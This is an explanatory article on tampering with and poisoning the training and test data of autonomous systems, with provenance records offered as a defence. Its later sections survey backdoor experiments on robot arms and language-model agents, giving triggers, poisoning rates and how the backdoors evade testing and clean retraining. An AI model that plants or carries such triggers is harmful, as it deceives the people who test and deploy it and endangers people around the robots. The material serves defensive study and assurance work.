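# Data Manipulation and Improper Deletion in the Development of Autonomous Systems, and Provenance Records as a Defence

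## Autonomous systems, development data and the records kept of it

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. Examples include self-driving cars, robots and software agents. Developers train these systems on data instead of writing out every rule, so a person who changes the data can change what the system does without changing its code. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and cybersecurity agencies in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, states that machine-learning models "learn their decision logic from data", so control over the data gives an attacker some control over the logic.

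Data manipulation is adding to or changing the data or its labels without authority or deceptively. Improper deletion is removing data without authority, beyond the authorised scope, or without a record. Either is usually called poisoning when someone does it to change how a trained model behaves. An engineer who overwrites labels without permission because he thinks they are wrong has manipulated the data but has not poisoned it.

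One proposed defence is the provenance record, a record of where data came from and everything that has happened to it since, including who or which program did it and when. The NSA guidance recommends keeping one for any data that goes into an AI system.

### What makes a system autonomous

An autonomous system can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated, according to *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a primer from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. *Cybersecurity Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, by Hamad, Prehofer and colleagues, defines autonomy in much the same way. A self-driving car qualifies because no one could list in advance every street scene it will meet. Many other machines run unattended without being autonomous. A welding arm that repeats a stored path all day is only automated, while an arm that looks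 into a bin of mixed parts and works out which one to grasp, and how, is autonomous.

An autonomous system can consist only of software. Dstl counts programs that raise security alerts in response to social media posts as autonomous systems, and Hamad and colleagues mention programs that trade goods. The most prominent examples now are software agents such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. When asked to fix a bug, it decides which files to read, what to edit and which tests to run. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 such products, notes that definitions of "agent" vary but tend to stress autonomy, the pursuit of goals and the ability to finish long tasks.

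The UK government's defence AI strategy describes five degrees of autonomy, from a machine that a human operates throughout to one that makes independent decisions within goals that humans set. Corrupted data can be a problem at any degree, but the problem gets worse as autonomy increases, because fewer people are in a position to stop a bad decision before it takes effect.

### From recorded examples to a released system

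Take a small delivery robot, of the sort that carries groceries along pavements. It is an invented case but an ordinary one. Its camera feeds a pedestrian detector, a model that draws a box around each person in the picture, and other software brakes when a box lies in the robot's path. The firm trains the detector on 1,048,576 labelled camera frames. Its own robots recorded 786,432 of them, three quarters of the total, and the other 262,144 come from a public dataset. (The total is 2 to the 20th, so the set halves exactly twenty times, which keeps the arithmetic of hashing simple.)

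Development runs roughly like this:

1. Staff take robots out and record frames, and an engineer downloads the public dataset.
2. Annotators draw a box around every pedestrian. The boxes are the labels, the answers that the model should learn to give.
3. Engineers clean the data, choose which frames to train on, and set others aside for testing.
4. A training program adjusts the model until its boxes come close to the annotators' boxes.
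5. Engineers may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific set, such as frames from the one snowy city where the robots will start work.
6. A validation team runs the model on the test frames and decides whether it is good enough.
7. The firm copies the model to its robots. They send back new frames, and some of those go into the next round of training.

The fourth step has no equivalent in conventional software. A detector of this kind is a network of simple units, and the strengths of the connections between them are numbers called weights. For each frame, the training program compares the network's boxes with the label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It usually goes through the whole set of frames several times. No one writes down what a pedestrian looks like. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that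 such models learn to do tasks from examples instead of from hand-written instructions.

Dstl points out that training data partly expresses the system's requirements. In ordinary software, a requirement such as "slow down when approaching an obstacle" is written in a specification and then in code that a colleague can review. In a robot trained on a million pictures, part of that requirement exists only as a pattern across the pictures, which nobody can review by reading.

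Unlike training data, test data affects the decision to release the model rather than the model's weights. It has to be separate from the training data, because using the same data for both is, in Dstl's comparison, like giving a student the exam paper and the answers together. Suppose the firm requires the detector to find 99% of the pedestrians in the test frames. The frames show 10,000 pedestrians and the detector misses 150, so it scores 98.5% and fails. If somebody quietly deletes the frames that show 60 of the missed pedestrians and no one else, the detector misses 90 out of 9,940. It now scores 99.1% and passes, although the model hasn't changed.

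The sequence runs more than once. The NSA guidance calls for repeating verification whenever new data or user feedback enters the model, and for giving that data the same protection as the original training set.

### Who can touch the data

Development data means all the data people use to build and approve a system: training data, labels, test data, and the metadata and logs that describe them. Different people handle each part.

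| Data | In the robot's case | Who can change or delete it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-house recordings | 786,432 frames from the firm's robots | Collection staff, data engineers, cloud administrators |
| Outside datasets | 262,144 public frames | The publisher and whoever hosts the files; after download, the same people as for in-house recordings |
| Labels | Boxes around pedestrians | Annotators and reviewers at a labelling firm, engineers who merge corrections |
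| Metadata | Time, place, camera, weather, "day" or "night" | Collection staff, data engineers, automatic tagging programs |
| Training and fine-tuning selections | The list of frames that go into each run | Machine-learning engineers, automated agents |
| Test data | Frames held back for the release decision | Validation engineers, often data engineers too |
| Logs | Training logs, crash reports, frames from the field | Engineers, component suppliers, cloud administrators |

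Changes to metadata can do harm even when the images are left untouched. If a script builds the training set by selecting frames tagged "night", changing that tag on a thousand frames removes them from training.

The spread across organisations is realistic. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, interviewed 20 experts along the supply chain for driving software, at a carmaker, its suppliers and a specialist annotation firm. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025) describes a tiered supply chain in car manufacturing, where first-tier suppliers deliver whole systems, such as perception sensors, to the carmaker, and second-tier suppliers deliver components to the first tier. The annotation firm in the interviews was in the second tier, so annotators may work two contracts away from the carmaker. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues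 (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a series of expert workshops, called the supply chain for autonomous systems deep and uncontrollable.

From the same interviews, Saeeda and colleagues catalogued 18 recurring kinds of annotation error. All of them can arise without ill will, so a bad label does not by itself prove manipulation. One interviewee recalled uncertainty over whether a pedestrian on a scooter should count as relevant. The list also includes limited review and logging. When a robot firm finds a missing box, the cause will usually be a tired annotator or a vague instruction, but without good logs the firm may be unable to distinguish such mistakes from sabotage.

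Cloud administrators and automated agents are easy to overlook in the table because their work isn't about the images themselves. A cloud administrator may never open a frame but can still have the access rights to delete all of them. Automated agents are newer, and one with permission to tidy a storage folder can relabel or remove files faster than people can follow. The NSA guidance takes its definition of data integrity from the US intelligence agencies, and that definition already covers such agents because it includes unexpected changes by "a person or NPE" (non-person entity).

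### Hashes, manifests, signatures and provenance records

Security engineers want data to have integrity, availability and authenticity. Integrity means that nobody has altered or destroyed the data without authority. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers the other two. Under its *availability* entry, people who need the data can get it promptly and reliably. Under its *authenticity* entry, the data came from its purported source.

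Definitions of integrity vary, and NIST's entry for the term lists more than twenty from different publications. Some mention only alteration, so on a literal reading a firm could lose half its frames and still report perfect integrity for the rest. Others also cover destruction or deletion, and one reads "Quality of being complete and unaltered." The wider sense is the useful one for training data. Checking that files are unaltered and checking that the collection is complete require separate tools.

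The first job can be done with a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, one of the functions in NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. NIST calls such functions secure because nobody can feasibly construct a message that matches a given hash, or find two different messages with the same hash.

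Suppose the robot firm hashes frame 417 on the day it arrives and keeps the value. A year later an engineer hashes the file again. If the two values match, the file is the same to the last bit. If they differ, the file has changed, but the engineer cannot tell from the hashes what changed. Someone may have painted out a pedestrian, or a program may have saved the picture again with different compression.

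Hashes of individual files don't reveal that a file is missing, because the remaining files still match. To detect missing files, the firm needs a manifest, which lists every item the dataset should contain and the hash of each. *The BagIt File Packaging Format (V1.0)* (Kunze, Littman and colleagues, 2018), which describes a widely used format from the library world, requires a manifest to list every content file exactly once. A package is complete if, among other things, every listed file is present, and valid if every hash also matches. The robot's manifest would have 1,048,576 lines, and its hashes, at 64 characters each, would take up about 67 megabytes, far less than the pictures.

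Anyone who can edit both the frames and the manifest can delete a frame and its line in the manifest, leaving a package that passes every check. Kunze and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their format to protect against corruption, not to withstand active attacks.

A digital signature reduces this weakness. The signer uses a secret key to compute a value from the manifest, and anyone with the matching public key can check that value. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, this gives assurance that the claimed signatory did sign and that the information has not changed since. An administrator who removes frame 417 and its line can no longer produce a manifest that passes the check, unless he also has the secret key. If a data engineer signs a manifest full of wrong labels, however, the signature shows who approved the labels, not that they are correct.

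A manifest describes the dataset at one moment, and a provenance record adds its history. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), an introduction to the web standard for such records, defines provenance as information about the "entities, activities, and people" involved in producing a piece of data, which others can use to judge its quality or trustworthiness. The record for frame 417 might show that the front camera of robot 12 recorded the frame on 3 March, the upload program hashed it that evening, and annotator 88 at the labelling firm drew two boxes on it on 9 March. It might also show that a script cropped the picture on 2 April, and that the cropped version was added as a new entry with its own hash and the signature of the engineer who ran the script. This follows the NSA guidance, which recommends signing the original, storing each lasting change as a new entry, and having the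 person who made the change sign it.

The frame in that history is registered at the evening upload. Registration is when the firm first hashes a data item and enters it in the provenance record. Comparing an item with its record can reveal only changes made after registration. In-house frames are registered within a few hours, but the public frames may have spent years on other people's servers before the firm downloaded and hashed them.

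Deletions need to be recorded too. Firms have good reasons to delete data, and under the NSA guidance older data may have to be removed even from an append-only database, where users can add entries but cannot change or remove them. If the record shows who authorised each deletion and what the authorisation covered, a checker can distinguish routine deletion from improper deletion. Hashes link the entries of such a log so that its owner cannot rewrite it undetected.

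### The argument for provenance records

The case for provenance records as a defence rests on five premises:

1. The behaviour of an autonomous system depends on its development data.
2. People or programs can alter or remove that data during development.
3. The alteration or removal leaves a mismatch with an earlier record.
4. The record itself can be trusted.
5. Somebody checks the record and acts on what the check shows.

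Suppose an administrator deletes 3,000 frames that show people in wheelchairs. The deletion matters only if it makes the detector worse at detecting wheelchair users, and it is possible only because his account has the right to delete. If he could not also rewrite the manifest, it still lists 1,048,576 frames while the folder holds 1,045,576, but someone has to check to find the mismatch. Under the NSA guidance, the firm would verify the database whenever a training run opens it and, if verification fails, abort the run and audit the whole database. If the firm skips that check to meet a deadline, it releases a detector trained without those frames, even if the manifest is accurate.

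The argument requires all five premises, and any one of them can be false even if the other four are true. The following sections test each one, starting with how strongly behaviour depends on data.

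## Why autonomous systems depend so heavily on data

A system that learns depends on its data for some of its behaviour. The stronger claim, that an autonomous system relies on data more than any other input, makes more sense as a claim about why otherwise identical systems behave differently. Suppose two delivery robots run the same code on the same hardware and face the same street, but only one brakes for a wheelchair user. The likeliest explanation is that they learned from different data. Data isn't literally the most necessary input, because a robot also needs code, a processor, a working camera and a charged battery, and is useless without any one of them.

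### Examples in place of written requirements

In conventional software, engineers can trace each piece of code back to the requirement behind it. They lose this check with a learned system because its training data holds part of the requirements. Dstl argues that learned systems are much less traceable. The robot firm can write "detect pedestrians" at the top of a specification, but nobody writes the lower levels, such as what a pedestrian looks like from behind in the rain.

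Models generalise, so a behaviour missing from the examples won't always be missing from the model. A detector trained on people walking and cycling may well detect someone on a scooter, though the firm can't count on it.

Dstl notes that some requirements go instead into the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training. Engineers can write it to penalise some errors more than others, such as mistaking a stop sign for a 50 mph sign. Anyone who can edit the formula can change what the model learns without altering any frames.

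### Data as evidence for release

People also rely on data to decide whether a system is fit to use. Deleting a few dozen awkward test frames was enough to change the robot's result from a fail to a pass, and Dstl warns that badly formed test data can produce too much confidence or too little.

Recorded driving can also serve as evidence outside the company. Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called FSD (Supervised), which steers and brakes while a human watches the road. Tesla's *Article 39*, a web page supporting the company's requests for regulatory exemptions, cites nearly 2 billion miles driven with the system in 2025 as the base for its safety analyses. According to the news site Electrek, experts have criticised Tesla's safety comparisons because the company counts crashes differently from the US road-safety agency whose figures it uses. Counting rules can affect such comparisons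 even when nobody has tampered with the logs. Deleting crash logs could also strengthen a system's case for approval, even though the system would be no safer.

### The loop from the road back to training

Once robots are at work, their recordings become training data for the next model. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, call this loop a data flywheel. Suppose the delivery robot brakes late for a woman pushing a pram. Under their scheme, roughly this would follow:

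1. Software or staff flag the misprediction, and the firm retrieves the frames.
2. An auto-labelling model draws new boxes on them, and automated checks and human reviewers look for its mistakes.
3. Engineers select the frames that fill gaps in the dataset, such as prams at dusk.
4. The firm retrains the detector on the enlarged set and tests it.
5. The firm installs the new detector on its robots, which go out and record again.

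Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes much the same loop at Alphabet's robotaxi company. A model called the Critic looks for poor driving, auto-labellers categorise the relevant recordings, and the company retrains its models and validates them in simulation.

The fleets behind these loops add miles quickly. Abbaspour and colleagues reported 9 billion supervised miles for Tesla and more than 100 million autonomous miles for Waymo, but both figures are now out of date. Waymo's safety page lists 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Carscoops reported that the count on Tesla's safety page has passed 10 billion supervised miles. Tesla's robotaxis have covered only about 10 million autonomous miles, and Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this total may include supervised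 driving.

Mileage is a poor guide to what a dataset contains, because firms train on a selection of what they record and most driving is uneventful. Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the US in November 2026 after repeated incidents in construction zones. Hundreds of millions of miles had not prevented these incidents, though a gap in the training data may not have been the cause.

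A corrupted batch can persist through the loop. Suppose someone deletes the bounding boxes around people in wheelchairs from 2,000 frames, and the next detector misses some wheelchair users as a result. If the firm also trains its auto-labeller on those frames, the auto-labeller may fail to label wheelchair users in new recordings, which then join the training set. Restoring the original 2,000 frames' labels then no longer repairs the dataset. The loop can also correct the damage. If a robot nearly hits a wheelchair user and somebody flags it, the firm will collect and relabel the frames it needs. But the detector gives no warning when it misses a person, so the incident has to be flagged some other way.

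### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of datasets

ISO/PAS 8800, the International Organization for Standardization's specification on AI safety in road vehicles, treats a dataset as something to engineer and check. Abbaspour and colleagues list nine properties from it: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. In their examples, a dataset without night scenes is incomplete if the car will drive at night, and training and test sets aren't independent if neighbouring frames of one video end up in both, because the test then contains near-copies of the training frames.

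The specification also sets out a lifecycle for the dataset. Engineers derive its requirements from the conditions in which the car will drive, then design and build it. They verify it against those requirements, validate it in realistic scenarios, and keep updating it after release as roads and conditions change.

Integrity and traceability are the properties most closely related to a provenance record. But in the lifecycle Abbaspour and colleagues describe, traceability mostly means linking each requirement to the work that implements and checks it. A firm could show which frames meet its night-driving requirement and still not know who last edited them.

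### How much driving models improve with more data

The largest published measurement comes from Waymo. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used recordings of the company's human safety drivers, 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of them, cut into 541 million overlapping training examples. Each example gave a model five seconds of traffic and asked it to predict the next 11 seconds of movement by Waymo's car and the road users around it. They trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million weights, and described the error with this formula:

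L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the prediction error, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training examples. E is the error that would remain however large N and D became, and A, B, α and β are constants. More examples shrink only the last term, so a model that is too small for its data gains little from extra recordings.

With ten times the computing power, the best model was about 4.3 times larger and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. At the same computing budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed far more data for its size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is partly because capturing less common driving situations takes a lot of recording.

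Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested driving models in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time. A run failed if the car collided, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as the computing used for training increased. The paper takes this to suggest that more data and computing can improve driving on real roads, though the test took place in simulation. The study also increased data, model size and computing together, so its results don't show how much of the gain came from data alone.

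Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, came closer to isolating the effect of data. Working mainly at the chipmaker NVIDIA, they built ten training sets ranging from 16 to 8,192 hours, each containing the previous set and twice its size. Their model turned camera images directly into a path for the next three seconds. They trained it on the smallest set 20 times over and the largest only twice, but the largest still involved about 51 times as much training, so the comparison didn't fully separate the effect of data from that of computing. According to the summary in *DriveVLA-W0* (2025), the gains were roughly log-linear, meaning each doubling of the data improved performance by about the same amount. *DriveVLA-W0* also cites a similar pattern in robots that handle objects, where performance rose with the variety of objects and surroundings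 in the training data.

These curves measure dependence on the amount of data, not on any particular item. If the robot firm lost 3,000 of its 1,048,576 frames at random, the last term in the formula above would grow by less than 0.3% for any β below 1, and nobody would notice. But a saboteur wouldn't choose frames at random. He might delete every frame with a wheelchair in it, and an average over all traffic could hide the effect. Baniodeh and colleagues mention an earlier driving study in which adding more rare scenarios brought significant gains, which suggests that the choice of frames matters as well as the number. Only poisoning experiments can show how much harm a small, well-chosen change can do.

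### Data compared with code, hardware and live input

| Input | What it contributes to the robot | How people check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | Braking rules, the training procedure, links between parts | Reading, testing, comparing versions |
| Development data | What counts as a pedestrian, and the evidence for release | Sampling, automated checks, testing the trained model |
| Hardware | Speed and numerical precision | Testing the model on the chip it will use |
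| Live sensor input | The street as it is now | Comparing sensors while the robot runs |

An engineer can read code line by line and work out what each line does, but training data is harder to inspect. At ten seconds a frame, viewing the robot's training set once would take about 2,900 hours, or nearly a year and a half of full-time work. Watching Waymo's 447,000 hours in real time would take one person more than 220 working years. Even then, the viewer could judge only whether each label looked right, not how each frame had changed the model's weights, and she would never see deleted frames.

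The contrast between code and data is less sharp in practice. Large programs run to millions of lines, and few engineers read all of them, so they mostly review changes. A firm can review changes to a dataset in much the same way if it keeps versions, and software can screen frames far faster than people can. Still, a reviewer can often predict the effect of a single edit to code, but rarely the effect of changing a single label.

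Hardware faults can be just as dangerous. Dstl points out that the chip in a finished system often stores numbers less precisely than the machines that trained the model, and that a correct decision is worthless if it arrives after the vehicle has hit a tree. But the same chip can run a good detector or a bad one, so the difference between them has little to do with the hardware.

Live sensor input comes closest to training data in importance. Alhabib and Yadav (2024), in *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles*, stress that a vehicle needs a constant, fast supply of readings and that no single sensor can provide everything. At any given moment, a robot needs its camera more than its training frames, which it no longer carries. But faults in training data can spread further. A muddy lens affects one robot until somebody wipes it, whereas a bad batch of labels affects every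 robot that runs the resulting model, possibly for years.

*Data Safety Guidance* (Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2024) recommends that engineers treat data as a "first-class citizen" in safety analysis, alongside software and hardware rather than far above them.

### Ways of depending less on data

Simulators can produce endless near misses without endangering anyone, but training in them can still depend on recorded data because they often contain recordings. The simulator in Baniodeh and colleagues' study mixed replayed traffic with simulated road users that had learned by imitation, so tampering with the underlying logs could change the simulated traffic too. If programmers build the simulator by hand, training depends more on their code and less on recordings. Waymo insists that nothing replaces real autonomous miles, though it has a commercial reason to say so because it has driven so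 many.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, can depend less on recorded data. A program can learn a board game purely by playing against itself, without any recordings. Recordings can still matter in driving. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares simulated drivers that learned by imitation with others that learned by reinforcement, and both improved as the number of recorded scenes in training rose. The imitation learners levelled off after about 20,000 scenes, and the reinforcement learners had nearly done so by 10,000. Reinforcement learning also depends on the reward function, which is code. Someone who removes the penalty for near misses can make the car drive more dangerously without changing any recordings.

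Dstl suggests a simple safety monitor, written as ordinary rules, that replaces a failed output with a default. This may be enough to bring the system to a safe stop, and engineers who trust the monitor can demand less of the learned part of the system. But the monitor can act only on the information that reaches it. A rule to brake when a detected object lies in the path does nothing if the detector missed the object. Some monitors are also partly learned. Waymo describes its onboard validation layer, which checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, as "AI-based".

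Extra sensors help with part of this. Waymo's cars combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so a car may still detect its surroundings in fog or with a blocked lens. Extra sensors do little about a bad label if the firm uses the same labels to train the software behind every sensor. They help more when a sensor's reading needs no label. Lidar can detect a solid object two metres ahead whatever the annotators called it, so a braking rule that uses lidar distances directly would protect the wheelchair user whom the detector missed.

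Finally, a firm may build on a model that another company has already trained. Waymo, for example, uses vision-language models (which handle pictures and text together) trained with Google's Gemini. They help its cars interpret scenes far outside their usual training data, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. The firm then needs fewer recordings of its own, but its system still depends on data that someone else collected and that the firm may be unable to inspect. Dstl warns of a similar risk in ready-made datasets, which can contain malicious items.

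### Where the claim holds

Data arguably matters most in end-to-end driving models such as Naumann and colleagues', which use little hand-written code between the camera image and the planned path. Robotaxis with maps, several kinds of sensor and a separate safety layer rely on a wider range of components. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that rivals' growing use of single end-to-end systems adds risk. Waymo's design still uses learned models for much of its perception and prediction, so bad data could do serious harm there too.

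In software agents, the underlying model depends heavily on data, but the firm that builds the agent often has no access to the model's training data. The firm controls its own instructions, tools and test cases, plus any data it uses for fine-tuning. Its own provenance records can cover little else.

Autonomous systems depend least on data when people program them with explicit rules. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, note that such systems are often easier to understand and verify than learned ones, though usually harder to scale up. One of their cases is Care-O-bot, a robot butler in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire. Sensors monitor the house and the people in it, and high-level rules control how the robot moves, speaks and uses its lights. An attacker would change Care-O-bot's behaviour by editing a rule, so a record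 of rule changes would protect its owners more than a record of training data.

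## Data manipulation during development

Researchers have poisoned training sets and run robots on the resulting models to find out how much harm a small, well-chosen change to the data can do. Most of these experiments date from 2026, and most of the attacks worked at least part of the time. The experiments cover only some kinds of data manipulation.

### What counts as manipulation

An addition or change to data counts as manipulation if it is either unauthorised or deceptive. An annotator who is authorised to draw bounding boxes therefore still manipulates the data if she knowingly draws a false one.

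An annotator who misses a pedestrian in heavy rain has made an honest error, because she had permission to label the frame and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. Drift involves no change to the recorded data. For example, if electric scooters become common in a city after the robot firm has finished recording there, the detector may perform worse on the street.

Engineers also alter data on purpose and with permission. They mirror, crop or darken frames to give the detector more variety, a practice called augmentation. A badly chosen augmentation can make the detector worse (mirroring a frame also mirrors the text on road signs), but it is a mistake rather than manipulation if the firm approved it and nobody disguised it.

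An attacker can also fool a finished robot through its sensors. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by placing a printed pattern in front of a robot arm, which then failed at its task in 42.5% of trials. That figure includes any failures that would have happened without the pattern. A record of the training data doesn't help against this kind of attack, because the attacker never touches that data.

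The boundary is less clear when a robot's recordings go back into training. Suppose someone stages fake street scenes in front of delivery robots, hoping the firm will train on the recordings. He has deceptively added to the training set, although the cameras worked correctly and he never opened a file.

### Adding, changing and relabelling

| Manipulation | In the delivery robot's case | Access the person needs |
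| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding items | Uploading doctored frames to the public dataset that the firm downloads | Often none inside the firm |
| Changing items | Painting a pedestrian out of a stored frame | Permission to overwrite image files |
| Changing labels | Erasing the boxes around people in wheelchairs | An annotator's account, or permission to overwrite label files |
| Changing test data | Relabelling pedestrians whom the detector missed | A validation engineer's account, or a data engineer's |

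Adding data is the easiest kind of manipulation for an outsider, since many datasets accept contributions from strangers. Other kinds of manipulation usually require an insider or a stolen account. Relabelling is hard to spot by looking through the images, because only the labels have changed.

Changing test data is most dangerous when someone also changes the training data. If someone erases the bounding boxes around wheelchair users from both sets, the detector learns to ignore wheelchair users, and the test counts each one it misses as a correct answer.

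### A careless labeller, a poor recording and a relabelled test

Suppose annotator 88, whom the labelling firm pays by the frame, works too fast and misses one pedestrian in twenty. This is bad work but not manipulation, because he has permission to label the frames and isn't hiding anything. Then he starts approving frames without opening them. This is manipulation because each approval is a false claim that he checked the frame, even though he has no interest in what the detector does and his labels may be no worse than before.

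Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, note that shared robotics datasets vary widely in quality, recording conditions and the intent of contributors. A hobbyist who uploads shaky, badly lit recordings to such a dataset has not manipulated it if he describes them honestly, but he has if he knowingly marks failed attempts as successes.

An engineer who relabels failed test cases is harder to judge. Suppose a robot's detector missed 150 objects labelled as pedestrians in its release test, and she finds that 60 of them are shop mannequins and posters. Once she removes those labels, the detector passes with 99.1%. Each correction is right, but she checked only the detector's recorded misses, so she could not find pedestrians that both the annotators and the detector overlooked. Ten of those would be enough to bring the score under the required 99%.

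If the firm lets her correct labels and she reports what she did, she has made a one-sided correction openly, and her manager can ask for a proper review. If she reports 99.1% as the score on the original test set, she has deceived whoever approves the release. The frames and labels would be identical in both cases. Judging such cases depends on what people knew, what they were allowed to do and what they disclosed, which the data alone can't show.

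### How a backdoor forms

Most of the experiments plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. Suppose someone slips 500 frames into the robot's training set in which a person carries an orange umbrella and has no box. Training might then go roughly like this:

1. At first the detector pays no attention to umbrellas and draws boxes around the people carrying them. The labels on the 500 frames count those boxes as errors, so the training program adjusts the weights to suppress them.
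2. Some of these adjustments make the detector draw fewer boxes everywhere. That raises the error on the ordinary frames, which are far more numerous, and later adjustments undo it.
3. Other adjustments suppress the box only when there is an orange umbrella in the picture. These reduce the error on the poisoned frames and cost almost nothing on the rest, so they remain.

Li and colleagues write the goal of training on poisoned robot data as a sum of two errors, which the training program makes as small as it can:

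−E_c[log f(a | x)] − E_b[log f(a′ | x′)]

In the left-hand term, x is what the robot sees and hears in a clean recording, a is the correct movement, and f(a | x) is the probability the model gives to that movement. E_c is the average over the clean recordings. The right-hand term is the same for the poisoned recordings, where x′ always contains the trigger and a′ is the movement the attacker wants. Since x never contains the trigger, a single model can make both terms small.

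The two goals interfere somewhat, especially when poisoned examples are rare. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, measured this in a robot model with 1% of its training data poisoned. Under ordinary training, the clean and poisoned recordings pulled the weights in conflicting directions about 68% of the time.

### Why ordinary test scores don't reveal it

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) uses two probabilities to describe a backdoor. The attack success rate is the chance that the model does what the attacker wants when the trigger is present, and the false-trigger rate is the chance that it does so when the trigger is absent. A test set without the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate. If none of the 10,000 test pedestrians carries an orange umbrella, the detector can score 98.5% with or without the backdoor. A competent attacker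 also keeps the false-trigger rate close to zero to avoid odd behaviour during testing.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained language models from scratch with and without poisoned data, then turned them into agents that type commands on a computer. The poisoned models could not have been identified from their test scores. On a set of general benchmarks, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. On a test of command-writing, the poisoned agents got the first part of the command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent.

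A firm could test for a trigger it suspected, such as an umbrella, but no test plan can cover every possible trigger. Researchers have also used a word in the instruction, a cup on the table and the starting position of a robot's arm. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likewise notes that language models with a backdoor behave normally under almost all conditions.

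Further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Huang and colleagues gave one of their poisoned models 5,000 extra training steps on clean recordings. The attack still worked in 73.4% of simulated runs, down from 86.4%, and the model's normal performance fell by five percentage points.

### Experiments on robot arms

The main robot experiments use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Bühler and Schutera, Huang and colleagues, and Li and colleagues each tested poisoned models on a real robot arm, as did Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *State Backdoor*.

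| Study | Models and tasks | Share poisoned | Result with the trigger | Normal success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bühler and Schutera | smolVLA, one task | 0.9% (3 of 323 recordings) | No success in 90 runs | About 50%, as without poison |
| Huang and colleagues | π0.5, four tasks | 1% (2 of 202 recordings per task) | Attacker's task completed in 46 of 80 runs | 60%, against 62.5% without poison |
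| Guo and colleagues | Five models, five tasks | 10% | Task failed in 89.5% to 98.3% of runs | Down by at most 3.7 percentage points |
| Li and colleagues | π0-fast, two target sequences | 4% | Attacker's task completed in 50% of runs | 60% |

Bühler and Schutera used the smallest amount of poisoned data, only three recordings. In their clean recordings, each 15 seconds long, a robot arm picks up a Lego brick and puts it on a black square. In the poisoned ones, the instruction contains a trigger word and the arm goes to a fixed position. After training on both the clean and poisoned recordings, the arm froze in that position whenever the trigger word appeared in its instructions.

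The result is a little weaker than it sounds, because the unpoisoned model also did worse when the trigger word appeared. It succeeded in only 25 of 90 runs with the word, compared with about half of the runs without it. Against that baseline of 25 successes, there were 6 with one poisoned recording and none with three. That is still a big effect for three recordings, though it comes from one task, one model and one trigger word.

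The study's design doesn't fully support applying its findings to community datasets. Bühler and Schutera poisoned their own recordings, not a shared dataset. They then projected the result onto the collection of about 22,900 recordings on LeRobot, an open-source robotics platform, where one per cent would be roughly 230 recordings. They leave open whether the attack would work at that scale.

Huang and colleagues attempted the harder goal of making the arm carry out a different task chosen by the attacker. When an extra blue cup stood on the table, the attack was meant to make the arm ignore its instructions, pick up the cup and place it on a plate. The arm did this in 46 of 80 runs and failed at its instructed task in 72. In simulation, the attack reached its goal 78.2% of the time, averaged over four models and four sets of tasks. The best earlier method reached 15.5% at the same 1% poisoning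 rate.

Much of that gain came from abilities that a saboteur with access only to the data wouldn't have. The attacker in this study can inspect the model, use it to refine the trigger object, and change the training procedure. In one simulated test, replacing the special training with ordinary training cut the success rate from 86.4% to 68.8%, and replacing the refined trigger with a plain one cut it to 20.4%. An attack by an annotator who can only edit recordings is closer to the plain-trigger case.

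Guo and colleagues assumed a weaker attacker, who can alter training data but knows nothing about the victim's model. The trigger is the arm's starting position, which a maintenance technician could set. Their attack had high success rates, but with a large share of the training data poisoned. Ten per cent of the robot firm's training set would be more than 100,000 frames. Their simulated results were also less consistent. On one set of long tasks, two of the five models failed in 43% to 46% of triggered runs, no more often than the unpoisoned versions failed without a trigger.

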